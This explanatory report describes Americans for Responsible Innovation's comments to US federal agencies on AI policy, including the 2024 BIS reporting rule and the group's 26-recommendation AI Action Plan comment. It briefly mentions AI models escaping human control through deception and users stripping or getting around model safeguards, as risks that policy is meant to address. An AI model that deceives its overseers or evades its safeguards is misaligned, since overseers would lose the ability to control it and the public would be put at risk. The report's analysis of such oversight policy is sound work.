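# Americans for Responsible Innovation's comments to US federal agencies on AI

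## What ARI is and how federal agencies take comments

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that works on US policy toward artificial intelligence. As part of that work, it submits public comments, which are written responses to federal agencies' formal requests for views. Anyone may submit one. ARI's comments are dated public records of its positions, addressed to the officials who can act on them.

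### The organization

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. Carson is president and Gastfriend is executive director. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, ARI says its mission is to help US policymakers develop a framework for fast-moving technologies that protects the public and still fosters innovation. It calls itself bipartisan and lists ten principles, including maintaining America's lead, regulating according to risk and avoiding regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator.

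*Our Priorities* lists the specific demands of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), many of which would give federal agencies more to do. ARI wants Congress to write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It wants developers of the largest models to report to the government, and advanced systems to be evaluated for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It also favors tighter export controls on advanced chips and on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It opposes preemption, federal action that would override state AI laws, until strong federal safeguards exist.

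Some of ARI's requests would suit the AI industry. ARI asks for easier permits for data centers and power generation, and for public money for AI research in medicine and materials science. It also asks for larger budgets for two agencies in the Commerce Department: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance and houses CAISI. Much of what ARI wants from the executive branch would therefore fall to the Commerce Department.

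ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations and from non-US entities. The institutional donors it names are Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving, and the individual donors include Carson and Gastfriend. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grantmaker associated with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Under its old name, it recommended a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years for general support, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

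Under US tax law, ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can advocate on public issues. These nonprofits don't have to disclose their individual donors, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* explains. ARI voluntarily publishes a list of donors, but it introduces the names with the word "including," so the list may be incomplete.

Most criticism of this kind of funding has covered a wider set of groups than ARI. Fortune (2025) reported an attack by David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, on the AI safety organizations that Moskovitz and other wealthy donors support. As background, the article described effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use data and reason to do the most good. Some of its members put preventing catastrophes such as rogue AI ahead of nearer problems. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI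 regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) made a similar complaint about Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two groups lobbying for AI laws in Republican-led states. Encode AI had taken money from Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies, and a former Open Philanthropy employee led the Secure AI Project. The article did not accuse ARI of anything, though ARI has funders from the same circle.

ARI maintains that it runs "fully independently" of its donors and works with both parties. It doesn't accept corporate money, which addresses the suspicion that AI companies might buy its views. These points are a weaker answer to Sacks's complaint, because a philanthropist worried about AI risk doesn't need to give orders to a group that already shares the worry.

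ARI also lobbies, and federal law requires it to disclose its lobbying every quarter. Its own registration took effect in March 2024, and U.S. Senate records show that an outside firm, Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, registered to lobby for it the same month. For July to September 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses. The report named two staff lobbyists: Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, a former senior counselor at the White House budget office. They lobbied the House and the Senate on AI governance and the AI items in a 2025 spending bill.

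Legis1, a political data service, put ARI's lobbying spending since April 2024 at $2.81 million in an item from about the spring of 2026. The figure is best treated as approximate, because the same item appears to have made an error about two of ARI's new lobbyists, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones. It described them as having no congressional experience, but the form their firm filed, Neil Hill Global Strategies' *Lobbying Registration*, lists posts for both with Senator Maria Cantwell and the Senate Commerce Committee. Even if the total is somewhat off, it is small by industry standards. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

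### How a comment works

Commenting costs far less than a lobbying campaign, and anyone can do it on the same terms. *How to effectively comment on regulations* (Looney 2018), a Brookings Institution guide, describes the steps. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, describing what it is considering and setting a deadline for comments. The notice often includes specific questions for the public. For a regulation, the agency also keeps a docket, a public file on regulations.gov that holds the notice, the supporting studies, the comments and eventually the final rule. Commenters type their views into a form or upload a document. After the deadline, the agency reviews the comments and decides what to do.

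How much it then owes the commenters depends on the kind of notice.

A proposed rule is a draft of a binding regulation. By law, the agency must consider the comments on it and respond to them in the preamble of the final rule, the explanatory text that comes before the regulation. If the agency rejects a suggestion, it has to give a reason, for instance that the suggestion is out of scope or that Congress never gave it the power. Looney describes this as a duty to respond to every comment, with similar ones grouped together. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described a narrower duty to consider and respond to "significant" comments, which in practice means those that raise a point serious enough to bear on the decision.

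Courts enforce this duty and can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious." Judges have ruled this way when agencies contradicted expert evidence without explanation, overlooked an important factor, or deferred too much to private parties. A well-documented comment can therefore matter even when the agency dislikes it, because it puts evidence on the record. If the agency ignores that evidence, anyone who later sues can cite the failure in court.

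Export controls are a large exception, and an important one for AI. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the ordinary notice-and-comment requirements when it writes export rules. BIS often invites comments anyway, sometimes after a rule has taken effect, but a commenter it ignores has much weaker grounds to challenge the rule in court.

Draft guidance sets out how an agency reads the law or what practices it recommends, and it does not bind the public. Much of NIST's work on AI is guidance of this kind. NIST may publish a draft, collect comments and issue a revised version, and it may explain its changes, but rulemaking law does not require it to respond to comments.

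An agency issues a request for information (RFI) even earlier, when it has questions but no draft. It uses the RFI to gather facts and opinions before deciding what to do. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, both advise the president and use RFIs on AI. An agency that issues an RFI does not have to reply to commenters. It can adopt an idea without credit or drop the subject altogether.

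These differences affect how far anyone can trace a comment's influence. With a proposed rule, the preamble often shows which arguments persuaded the agency and why. After an RFI or draft guidance, the only evidence may be a resemblance between the comment and the policy that followed. If the government later adopted a policy ARI recommended, officials may have taken it from ARI, from one of many other commenters, or from a plan they already had.

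Agencies also do not count comments as votes. Looney stresses that they must base regulations on law, facts and analysis, and that explaining what a rule would do in practice is more persuasive than simply stating support. Under Executive Order 12866, issued by President Clinton in 1993, executive agencies weigh the costs and benefits of a rule against the alternatives, including having no rule. The most useful comments therefore supply data, answer the questions in the notice, or propose a cheaper way to achieve the same goal. This puts an advocacy group at some disadvantage. A chipmaker can tell BIS how much a licensing rule would cost it in lost sales, but ARI sells no chips and trains no frontier models, so it has to rely on published research, legal argument and the quality of its proposals.

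### Comments and ARI's other advocacy

Filing a comment with an agency is different from lobbying. Lobbying Congress aims to influence legislation or spending, and happens largely in private meetings. The public learns the amount spent, the lobbyists' names and the general subject, but not what anyone said. Companies and advocacy groups can also lobby the executive branch. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in 2026. A written comment on the public record does not meet the legal definition of a lobbying contact, so ARI's quarterly lobbying reports don't show how many comments it files.

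The signatories of a letter to the White House choose whether to publish it. No procedure requires a notice, docket or deadline, and the president's staff can leave the letter unanswered. Organizations make joint appeals of this kind to show broad support. In September 2026, for example, Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized a call by more than two dozen organizations for the White House to release its AI framework.

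ARI often issues press statements for reporters, legislators and the public. In the autumn of 2026, it praised a bill on chatbots for children, urged the Senate to pass protections for AI whistleblowers, and raised concerns about draft legislation from Anthropic. Such statements can show where ARI stands on a subject, but they are not evidence that it filed a comment on it.

### Four terms in the comments

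The notices and the replies to them share a technical vocabulary, and four terms recur.

A *dual-use foundation model* is a broadly capable AI model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. An example would be a general-purpose chatbot that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. The phrase comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. "Dual-use" is an older export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses.

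An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama 3. Researchers can examine it closely, and small firms can build on it without paying its developer for each use. But the developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards.

A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow. ARI's home page, *AI Policy Advocacy in the Public Interest*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that the compute used to train frontier systems has grown 4.2-fold a year since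 2010. At that pace, a developer whose largest training run used a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 19 months.

*Know-your-customer (KYC) checks* require a seller to verify who its customers are and to examine risky ones more closely. Banks have long used them to guard against money laundering. ARI wants the same checks for US cloud providers, which rent out computing power. If a newly formed company with no visible business asked to rent thousands of advanced chips, a KYC rule would require the provider to find out who owns the company before agreeing. Without such a rule, a Chinese developer that export controls bar from buying the chips might rent them through a front company.

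### Confirmed filings

The confirmed list of ARI's comments to federal agencies has one entry:

- March 2025: comment on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's program for AI policy, in response to a request for information.

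## The 2024 inquiries on open models, misuse and reporting

Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, assigned tasks to more than 50 federal entities, according to MacKenzie in the ARI press statement *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*. As a result, three Commerce Department agencies sought public comment in 2024. NTIA asked what the government should do about open-weight models, NIST drafted advice on preventing misuse, and BIS proposed that the largest developers report to it every quarter. ARI has no confirmed comment in any of the three proceedings. Its known statements from the period are letters to Congress and press releases, which focus more on the agencies and the order than on the details under discussion.

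All three proceedings concerned dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models that learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work in a wide range of contexts. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that they do, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The BIS proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), gives examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Models with safeguards still meet the definition, so a chatbot that refuses to help with a weapon qualifies if it could help once someone removed the refusals.

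### Open-weight models

The order told the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of open-weight models and to report to the president on how to regulate them. NTIA issued its request for comment in February 2024, under docket NTIA-2023-0009, without a draft rule. It asked how degrees of openness differ and how the risks and benefits of releasing weights compare with those of keeping them closed. The U.S. Department of Commerce announcement also listed the most contested question, whether the government should guide, support or restrict the availability of weights. The public had 30 days to answer, and NTIA (2024) reported more than 300 comments.

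The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, argued that restrictions would fail to reduce the risk while slowing innovation, weakening competition and hurting the United States abroad. It pointed to earlier disputes over encryption. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of strong encryption software, although the methods were already public. The comparison is only partly convincing. A competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description, but only a few companies could afford to train a frontier model, so there would have been far fewer possible sources of leaks under a limit on releasing weights. The Center's argument is stronger for models already released, since no rule could recall the copies.

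NTIA published its report on July 30, 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights immediately but to build up its ability to monitor them, and to consider restrictions later if the evidence supported them, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The argument depended on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. On weapons, NTIA found that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help than material on the internet. It warned that later models might, especially if they trained on confidential or specialized data or became much better at multi-step reasoning.

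The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024) welcomed NTIA's report for recognizing open models' benefits to public safety, competition and research. The Center for Data Innovation also got most of what it wanted, although NTIA left open the possibility of future restrictions. BIS left open models out of the export framework it issued in January 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds New AI Export Control Framework* praised the framework, but ARI later sought to extend export controls to open models.

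### Guidance on misuse

NIST's AI Safety Institute released the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, known as AI 800-1, on July 26, 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) describes it as a set of voluntary practices developers can use to keep people from deliberately causing harm with their models. The draft first advises developers to anticipate how someone might misuse a model, and later advises them to stop development if a model shows significant misuse risk.

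The sharpest objection to the advice to stop came from NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, which argued that much of American industry would never have existed if earlier inventors had followed it. NetChoice also quoted NIST's admission in the draft that "it is difficult to accurately emulate threat actors and misuse," and complained that NIST asked developers to predict misuse anyway.

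The historical argument is weak because the draft was not binding and most earlier inventions did not threaten to help an amateur build a biological weapon. The argument about measurement is better, because if developers can't reliably imitate a determined attacker, their tests may lead them to release a dangerous model as easily as to hold back a harmless one. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) raised the same problem but proposed a milder remedy, asking NIST to supply technical guidance where it existed and to label the other practices "aspirational."

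The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) commended the institute and asked that the draft also cover systems of several AI agents, where one misuse can spread through the network. The Center also wanted a way to report incidents after a model's release, which would partly make up for the weakness of pre-release testing by letting developers learn from misuse their tests had missed.

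ARI's known contribution in these months was about the institute itself. In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) led a coalition letter asking Congress to write the institute into law before the end of the year. Accenture also signed. The signatories argued that a permanent institute would give NIST's work on AI safety more certainty, and that without one other countries might set the rules for the technology. The letter does not show ARI's opinion of the AI 800-1 draft, because a signatory could want a permanent institute and still dislike the draft.

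The institute published a second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration. It gave more guidance to companies in the AI supply chain other than the original developer. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) noted that several changes matched the advocacy group's earlier suggestions, including more detail on timing over a model's life. The group sent the comment in March 2025, two months after the new president had revoked the order. No final version is known. A third-party catalog entry added in September 2025, TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), still listed the document as a second public draft.

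### The BIS reporting rule

Of the three agencies, only BIS proposed binding obligations. It had already sent selected AI companies a mandatory one-off survey in January 2024. In September it proposed to make the reporting regular, under docket BIS-2024-0047, and gave the public until October 11 to comment.

The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information about the industries that national defense depends on. BIS therefore justified the rule in terms of military supply, saying the government needed to know which companies were building advanced models, whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defense equipment, and what an adversary might do with them.

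A company above either of two thresholds would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each notice had to cover plans for the following six months, so a company that expected to start a large training run in August would have had to declare it by April 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Follow-up questions carried a seven-day deadline. After a notice, a company with nothing further to declare still had to confirm that fact for seven quarters. The questions had to cover:

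- current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, and the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker to find flaws, and what the company had done about them
- other information on safety, reliability or risks to national security

BIS could also ask about anything else it thought relevant. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) attributed much of the rule's importance to this power. Companies already shared some safety information voluntarily, but they chose what to share and when. Under the rule, BIS would have made those choices, and companies that refused could have faced civil and criminal penalties.

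### The two compute thresholds

One threshold, for training, kept the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations and counted later fine-tuning as well as the initial learning from data. The other, for hardware, required a company to report any computing cluster whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second and that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, with a training threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower.

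The two figures fit together. A cluster exactly at the hardware threshold, running at full speed, would reach the training threshold in

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, the same run would take about 29 days. A cluster a tenth as large would escape the hardware test, but its owner would still have to report a training run that crossed 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 116 days at full speed. The hardware test thus told BIS who could train a very large model quickly, and the training test caught companies that took longer.

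*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, objected to computing thresholds on the ground that computation is a poor measure of risk. The rule offers some support for this objection. The duty to notify depended only on how much computation went into a model, even though the order defines a dual-use foundation model by what it can do. BIS acknowledged that its training threshold exceeded the computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so a dangerous model below it would have gone unreported. The much lower threshold for biological models is a further concession that a small model can be dangerous if it learns from the right data.

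The objection is less damaging because crossing the threshold led only to a set of questions, not to a ban or a license requirement. The answers would have included the evidence about capabilities that a measure of computation can't provide. A test of capabilities also couldn't have given BIS the six months' notice it wanted.

ARI's priorities include reporting of this kind, so it agreed with the general aim of the rule. It is unclear whether ARI would have defended the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and in 2026 it proposed one based on spending. In a June 2024 letter to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) also backed BIS's request for an additional $31.4 million, citing economic advantage and national security.

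### How often to report, and whether BIS could ask

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) accepted reporting but wanted it once a year. BIS had estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year and counted between zero and 15 companies above the thresholds. The Chamber divided the hours by 15 and wrongly concluded that BIS expected each company to spend at most 333 hours. That is the average if all 15 companies report, and with only five it would be 1,000. The Chamber's members provided better evidence, indicating that the estimate was too low because each report would need input from engineers, model testers, sales forecasters and lawyers. The Chamber gave no estimate of its own. Even a burden several times larger would be modest for companies that BIS described as well-resourced.

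Yearly reports would also have given BIS much less warning. If each notice still covered only the next six months, a company could plan and complete a training run in the other half of the year before BIS heard about it. In its comment, as Bullock describes it, Anthropic asked for reports every six months and more time to answer questions. That was the better compromise because two notices a year would still have covered all twelve months, although BIS would have learned late of any run that a company planned and finished between notices.

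The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule entirely. It argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law and that the administration was abusing it to regulate an industry in peacetime. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, when he complained that collecting industrial data in peacetime under the section of the act that the rule relied on would intrude on American businesses. Agencies had mostly used that section for one-off studies, including one of the AI industry in 1994. The rule's indefinite reporting duty went further.

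Bullock still thought the legal argument was weak. The act defines national defense broadly enough to include critical infrastructure, and nothing in it forbids continuous surveys. Presidents of both parties had also used it for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock also doubted that anyone would sue, because the likely plaintiffs were the leading AI companies, and none of those that commented opposed mandatory reporting in principle. OpenAI came closest to resisting when it asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers.

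### After the order's revocation

Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course, which it did within three months. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and many other Biden measures on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to a law firm's alert, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). On January 23 he ordered agencies to undo policies they had made under the revoked order, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that condemned the decision. By then agencies had frozen work on such policies, Gastfriend said in a press statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

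ARI's response to the repeal was restrained. It noted that developers of frontier AI would no longer have to share safety test results with the government, but Gastfriend added that Trump still had "a strong foundation" for AI policy, dating back to an order from his first term. The quarterly system had also never taken effect, which limited the loss.

No final BIS rule or formal notice of withdrawal has come to light. The proposal had also cited the Defense Production Act and an older executive order that delegated the act's powers to the Commerce Department, so BIS probably kept the legal power to demand reports after the revocation but was no longer under a presidential order to do so.

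## The March 2025 comment on the AI Action Plan

Three days after revoking President Biden's AI order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. OSTP then asked the public what the plan should contain. According to NITRD, the federal computing research program that helped run the request, the notice came out on February 6, 2025, and the comment period ended on March 15. NITRD later posted 10,068 responses, which OSTP was not required to answer.

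Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) filed its comment on March 14. The comment grouped 26 recommendations under the three aims in Trump's order: national security (1 to 9), human flourishing (10 to 17) and economic competitiveness (18 to 26). Its tone was friendly to the administration. Gastfriend was blunter in MacKenzie's press release, *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda*. He warned that a hands-off approach could repeat the mistakes of social media policy.

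ARI based its case for urgency on the growth of computing power, which it said had risen more than 1,000-fold for a next-generation model since the end of Trump's first term. It reached that figure by compounding the research firm Epoch AI's estimate of 4.5-fold annual growth over 4.6 years. Only about 4.2 years had passed when ARI filed, which gives roughly 550-fold, though the error doesn't affect the argument much.

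### The security proposals

ARI considered biology and cybersecurity the most likely sources of an AI catastrophe within four years. It wanted the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to regularly assess how new models changed those risks and report to the National Security Council and OSTP. It also wanted AISI to test foreign models such as DeepSeek R1, a Chinese system released that January, to measure how far ahead the United States was. This gave the administration a reason to keep an institute it had inherited from Biden.

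Recommendation 2 would require any lab that develops state-of-the-art models and holds a government contract to demonstrate robust safeguards against helping someone make weapons of mass destruction. ARI suggested one possible test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge. The test fits the recommendation poorly because it measures a model's knowledge, not whether a determined user could get around the model's refusals. Officials would also need testers who try to do that.

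The next proposal is for cases where such safeguards fail. Someone who obtains the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen still has to get the DNA, either by ordering it from a company or by making it with a benchtop synthesizer. OSTP's 2024 framework on DNA synthesis called for sellers to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. ARI wanted to keep the framework and sort customers by risk, so that trusted laboratories would face fewer checks and suspicious buyers more. But the framework had a large gap. It set requirements only for recipients of federal research funding, so a buyer with private money could look for a seller that didn't screen.

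ARI asked the government to look for weaknesses in power grids and other critical infrastructure that the next generation of AI models, not just the current one, could exploit. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would work on this with AISI and help private owners decide where to spend money on protection.

ARI's case for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in cloud computing focused more on inference (running a trained model) than on training. It argued that designing a virus might take a single copy of a model, but that large-scale hacking, scams and radicalization depend on thousands of copies running at once. Running that many takes a lot of computing power, and a cloud provider can see who is renting it. Existing checks focused on foreign customers and large training runs, so they could miss a foreign group that rented through an American intermediary. ARI therefore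 wanted the government to use its contracts to push cloud companies toward stricter checks. It also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with export controls for cloud services, and asked the administration to keep and adjust Biden's AI diffusion framework for chip exports.

KYC checks on cloud computing would miss the many scammers who would never rent chips. These scammers could pay for a commercial chatbot instead, and the cloud provider's customer would then be the AI company. The checks would mainly catch groups that run their own copies of open-weight or stolen models.

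ARI proposed that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA help frontier labs protect their research secrets and model weights from theft. It called the labs' current defenses "woefully inadequate" against foreign governments. Under recommendation 9, intelligence agencies would also offer the labs regular penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break into a network and report how they did it. Labs could decline, unless they wanted sensitive government contracts or leased federal land for their data centers.

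### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Two proposals under economic competitiveness also concern safety. In one, ARI asked for a confidential channel through which labs could voluntarily tell policymakers about dangerous or harmful behavior by AI. Companies might be more candid if their reports didn't immediately become news, but those with the most embarrassing incidents could still choose not to report them.

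Whistleblower protection would partly make up for this, because an employee could report what the company had left out. ARI wanted to protect employees who report dangerous activity through proper channels "even if that activity is not clearly illegal." Few laws cover AI development, so an employee could see something dangerous that broke none of them. ARI modeled its proposal on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Allegations Program, which takes confidential safety complaints from people in the nuclear industry. The commission also licenses nuclear plants and can order them to fix problems. No federal agency has comparable power over AI labs, so a similar program for AI could protect the employee without removing the danger.

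### Science, consumer protection and the workforce

In much of the rest of the comment, ARI asked for money, staff or faster approvals. In medicine, it wanted the National Institutes of Health to prioritize AI for drug discovery and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to prepare for more clinical trials. It asked the National Science Foundation to fund AI research tools, and federal health systems such as the Department of Veterans Affairs to test medical AI under lighter rules. In materials science, it proposed research into better batteries and into substitutes for rare-earth elements, which come mostly from China. Lithium-ion batteries often store about 270 watt-hours per kilogram, while the theoretical limit for lithium-air designs is around 11,000.

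On consumer protection, ARI wanted a Justice Department unit for AI scams that target older people. It supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. It also asked the administration to work with Congress on a privacy law.

ARI recommended vocational training for jobs that AI will create or is unlikely to replace, and AI training for federal employees. It asked for faster permits for data centers, chip factories and power lines, with model rules for states and cities. ARI also wanted the government to pay salaries that could attract AI experts with private-sector offers, and asked agencies to spare technical staff as far as possible in any layoffs.

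### Contracts in place of new law

ARI said it chose proposals the executive branch could start on in 2025. A few, such as the privacy law, needed Congress to act. But four of the nine security recommendations (2, 6, 8 and 9) relied on government contracts, which can set conditions for suppliers without a law covering the whole industry.

Suppose a lab with a state-of-the-art model wants a defense contract to analyze classified intelligence. Under recommendation 2, it would have to show that the model has robust safeguards against helping to create biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Under recommendation 9, it would have to let intelligence agencies test its network regularly, and should then fix any flaws with their help. ARI made eligibility depend on taking part in this testing but set no passing grade or deadline for repairs, so a lab that did badly could apparently still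 win the contract.

A competitor that sold an equally capable model only to businesses and consumers could release it without showing the government any safeguards, and could refuse the penetration tests unless it leased a federal site. If it supplied an office chatbot to a civilian agency, it would have to meet the weapons condition but probably not the testing requirement, which applied to defense and other sensitive contracts.

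This is a serious limitation for a policy meant to prevent catastrophes, because a terrorist would choose the model with the weakest safeguards, whoever made it. The approach works best if every leading American developer wants federal business. Even then, it does not cover foreign developers such as DeepSeek, and the government might waive a condition for a supplier it badly needs. Still, the approach needs no vote in Congress, so as a first step it is better than waiting for a law that may never pass.

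### Opposing responses

R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, told OSTP that agencies should enforce existing laws, such as those on product recalls, civil rights and unfair and deceptive business practices, before writing new ones for AI. It wanted NIST's work to stay voluntary and asked for federal preemption of state AI laws or, failing that, a "learning period moratorium" on new AI regulation at every level of government. Americans for Prosperity (2025), an advocacy group linked to the foundation that opposed the BIS reporting rule, also called for a moratorium. It preferred rules that target specific harmful uses and apply after harm occurs.

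The case for relying on existing law is good where the harm is familiar and the victim can recover. Fraud is already illegal, and ARI itself proposed more prosecutors to deal with scams. The case is much weaker for a biological weapon, because punishing the attacker afterward would not stop an epidemic. R Street also objected that the Biden administration had created AISI without authorization from Congress. ARI had been asking Congress for that authorization since 2024, though it wanted a stronger institute than R Street did.

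Preemption of state AI laws was a major subject in the docket. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, supported it, according to Just Security's survey of the responses. ARI opposes preemption for now, but its comment did not discuss state AI laws.

### Comparison with the July 2025 plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. In the table below, "adopted" means only that the plan contains the main part of what ARI requested.

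| ARI's recommendation | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AISI tests for security risks, including foreign models | Tests of US and foreign models by AISI's successor, CAISI | Adopted |
| 2. Weapons safeguards as a contract condition | No such condition | Absent |
| 3. DNA synthesis screening | A requirement for institutions with federal research funds, with enforcement | Adopted |
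| 4. Defense of critical infrastructure | A center for sharing information about AI threats, but no program to test for future attacks | Partly adopted |
| 6. KYC checks for cloud computing | Nothing | Absent |
| 8. Intelligence agencies' help with lab security | A general commitment to work with developers | Partly adopted |
| 9. Penetration tests of labs | Nothing | Absent |
| 10. Drug discovery and FDA capacity | No specific program | Absent |
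| 11–12. AI for medical research and patient care | Automated laboratories, and trials under lighter rules at agencies such as the FDA | Partly adopted |
| 13–14. Rare-earth substitutes and batteries | General support for AI in materials science | Partly adopted |
| 15. Justice Department unit on scams | Nothing | Absent |
| 16. Deepfakes | Standards for detecting fake evidence, but no support for the DEFIANCE Act | Partly adopted |
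| 17. Privacy law | Nothing | Absent |
| 18–19. Training for workers and federal staff | Apprenticeships, retraining, and AI tools and training for federal staff | Adopted |
| 20. Funding for AISI and work on reliability | A research role for CAISI, but no budget | Partly adopted |
| 21. Confidential incident reporting | Incident response and sharing of vulnerabilities, but no confidential channel for labs | Partly adopted |
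| 22. Whistleblower protection | Nothing | Absent |
| 23. Faster federal permits | Exemptions and faster reviews for data centers, chip factories and power | Adopted |
| 24. Model permitting rules for states and cities | Nothing | Absent |
| 25. Hiring of AI experts | Recruitment of researchers, but nothing on salaries | Partly adopted |
| 26. Protection of technical staff from layoffs | Nothing | Absent |

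By this rough count, which excludes the two recommendations on export controls, the White House adopted five proposals, adopted ten in part and left out nine. It most often adopted proposals to give agencies more work, and left out most of those that would have put new demands on AI or cloud companies.

The White House was willing to attach conditions to federal money, but it didn't use contracts for the purpose ARI had in mind. It told agencies to contract only with developers of leading language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias," and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funds. The bias condition may also be harder to apply. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers warned that bias can be "in the eye of the beholder."

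Carson, speaking for ARI, welcomed the plan's provisions on biosecurity, evaluations and incident response but objected to its treatment of state AI laws. He described the plan as increasing oversight while avoiding firm regulation, which fits the pattern in the table. His statement appears in Iyer's (2025) collection, *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*.

These matches don't show that ARI influenced the plan, because many of the 10,068 published responses made similar points. Just Security found that Anthropic and others also asked the government to keep AISI, and the Center for Data Innovation wanted to keep it but change its focus. Groups with opposing views could also claim success. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025) praised the same plan and mentioned the group's own comment.

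The plan's provisions on DNA screening closely match ARI's proposals, but this does not show that ARI influenced the plan, because the administration was already moving in that direction. On July 9, 2025, two weeks before the plan came out, ARI published *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025), which was a policy report, not a comment in a docket. The report criticized letting DNA sellers vouch for their own compliance and proposed that independent testers place dangerous orders to see whether sellers caught them. It also called for a way to detect customers who split a dangerous sequence among several sellers. The plan likewise rejected "voluntary attestation" and called for sellers to share data about suspicious customers. But Trump had already ordered OSTP in May to revise the framework so that screening would be "verifiable."

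### The main proposals in late 2026

Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Implementation has been disappointing so far on DNA screening. Trump's May 2025 order gave OSTP 90 days, until early August 2025, to revise or replace the DNA screening framework. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not determine whether OSTP had done so.

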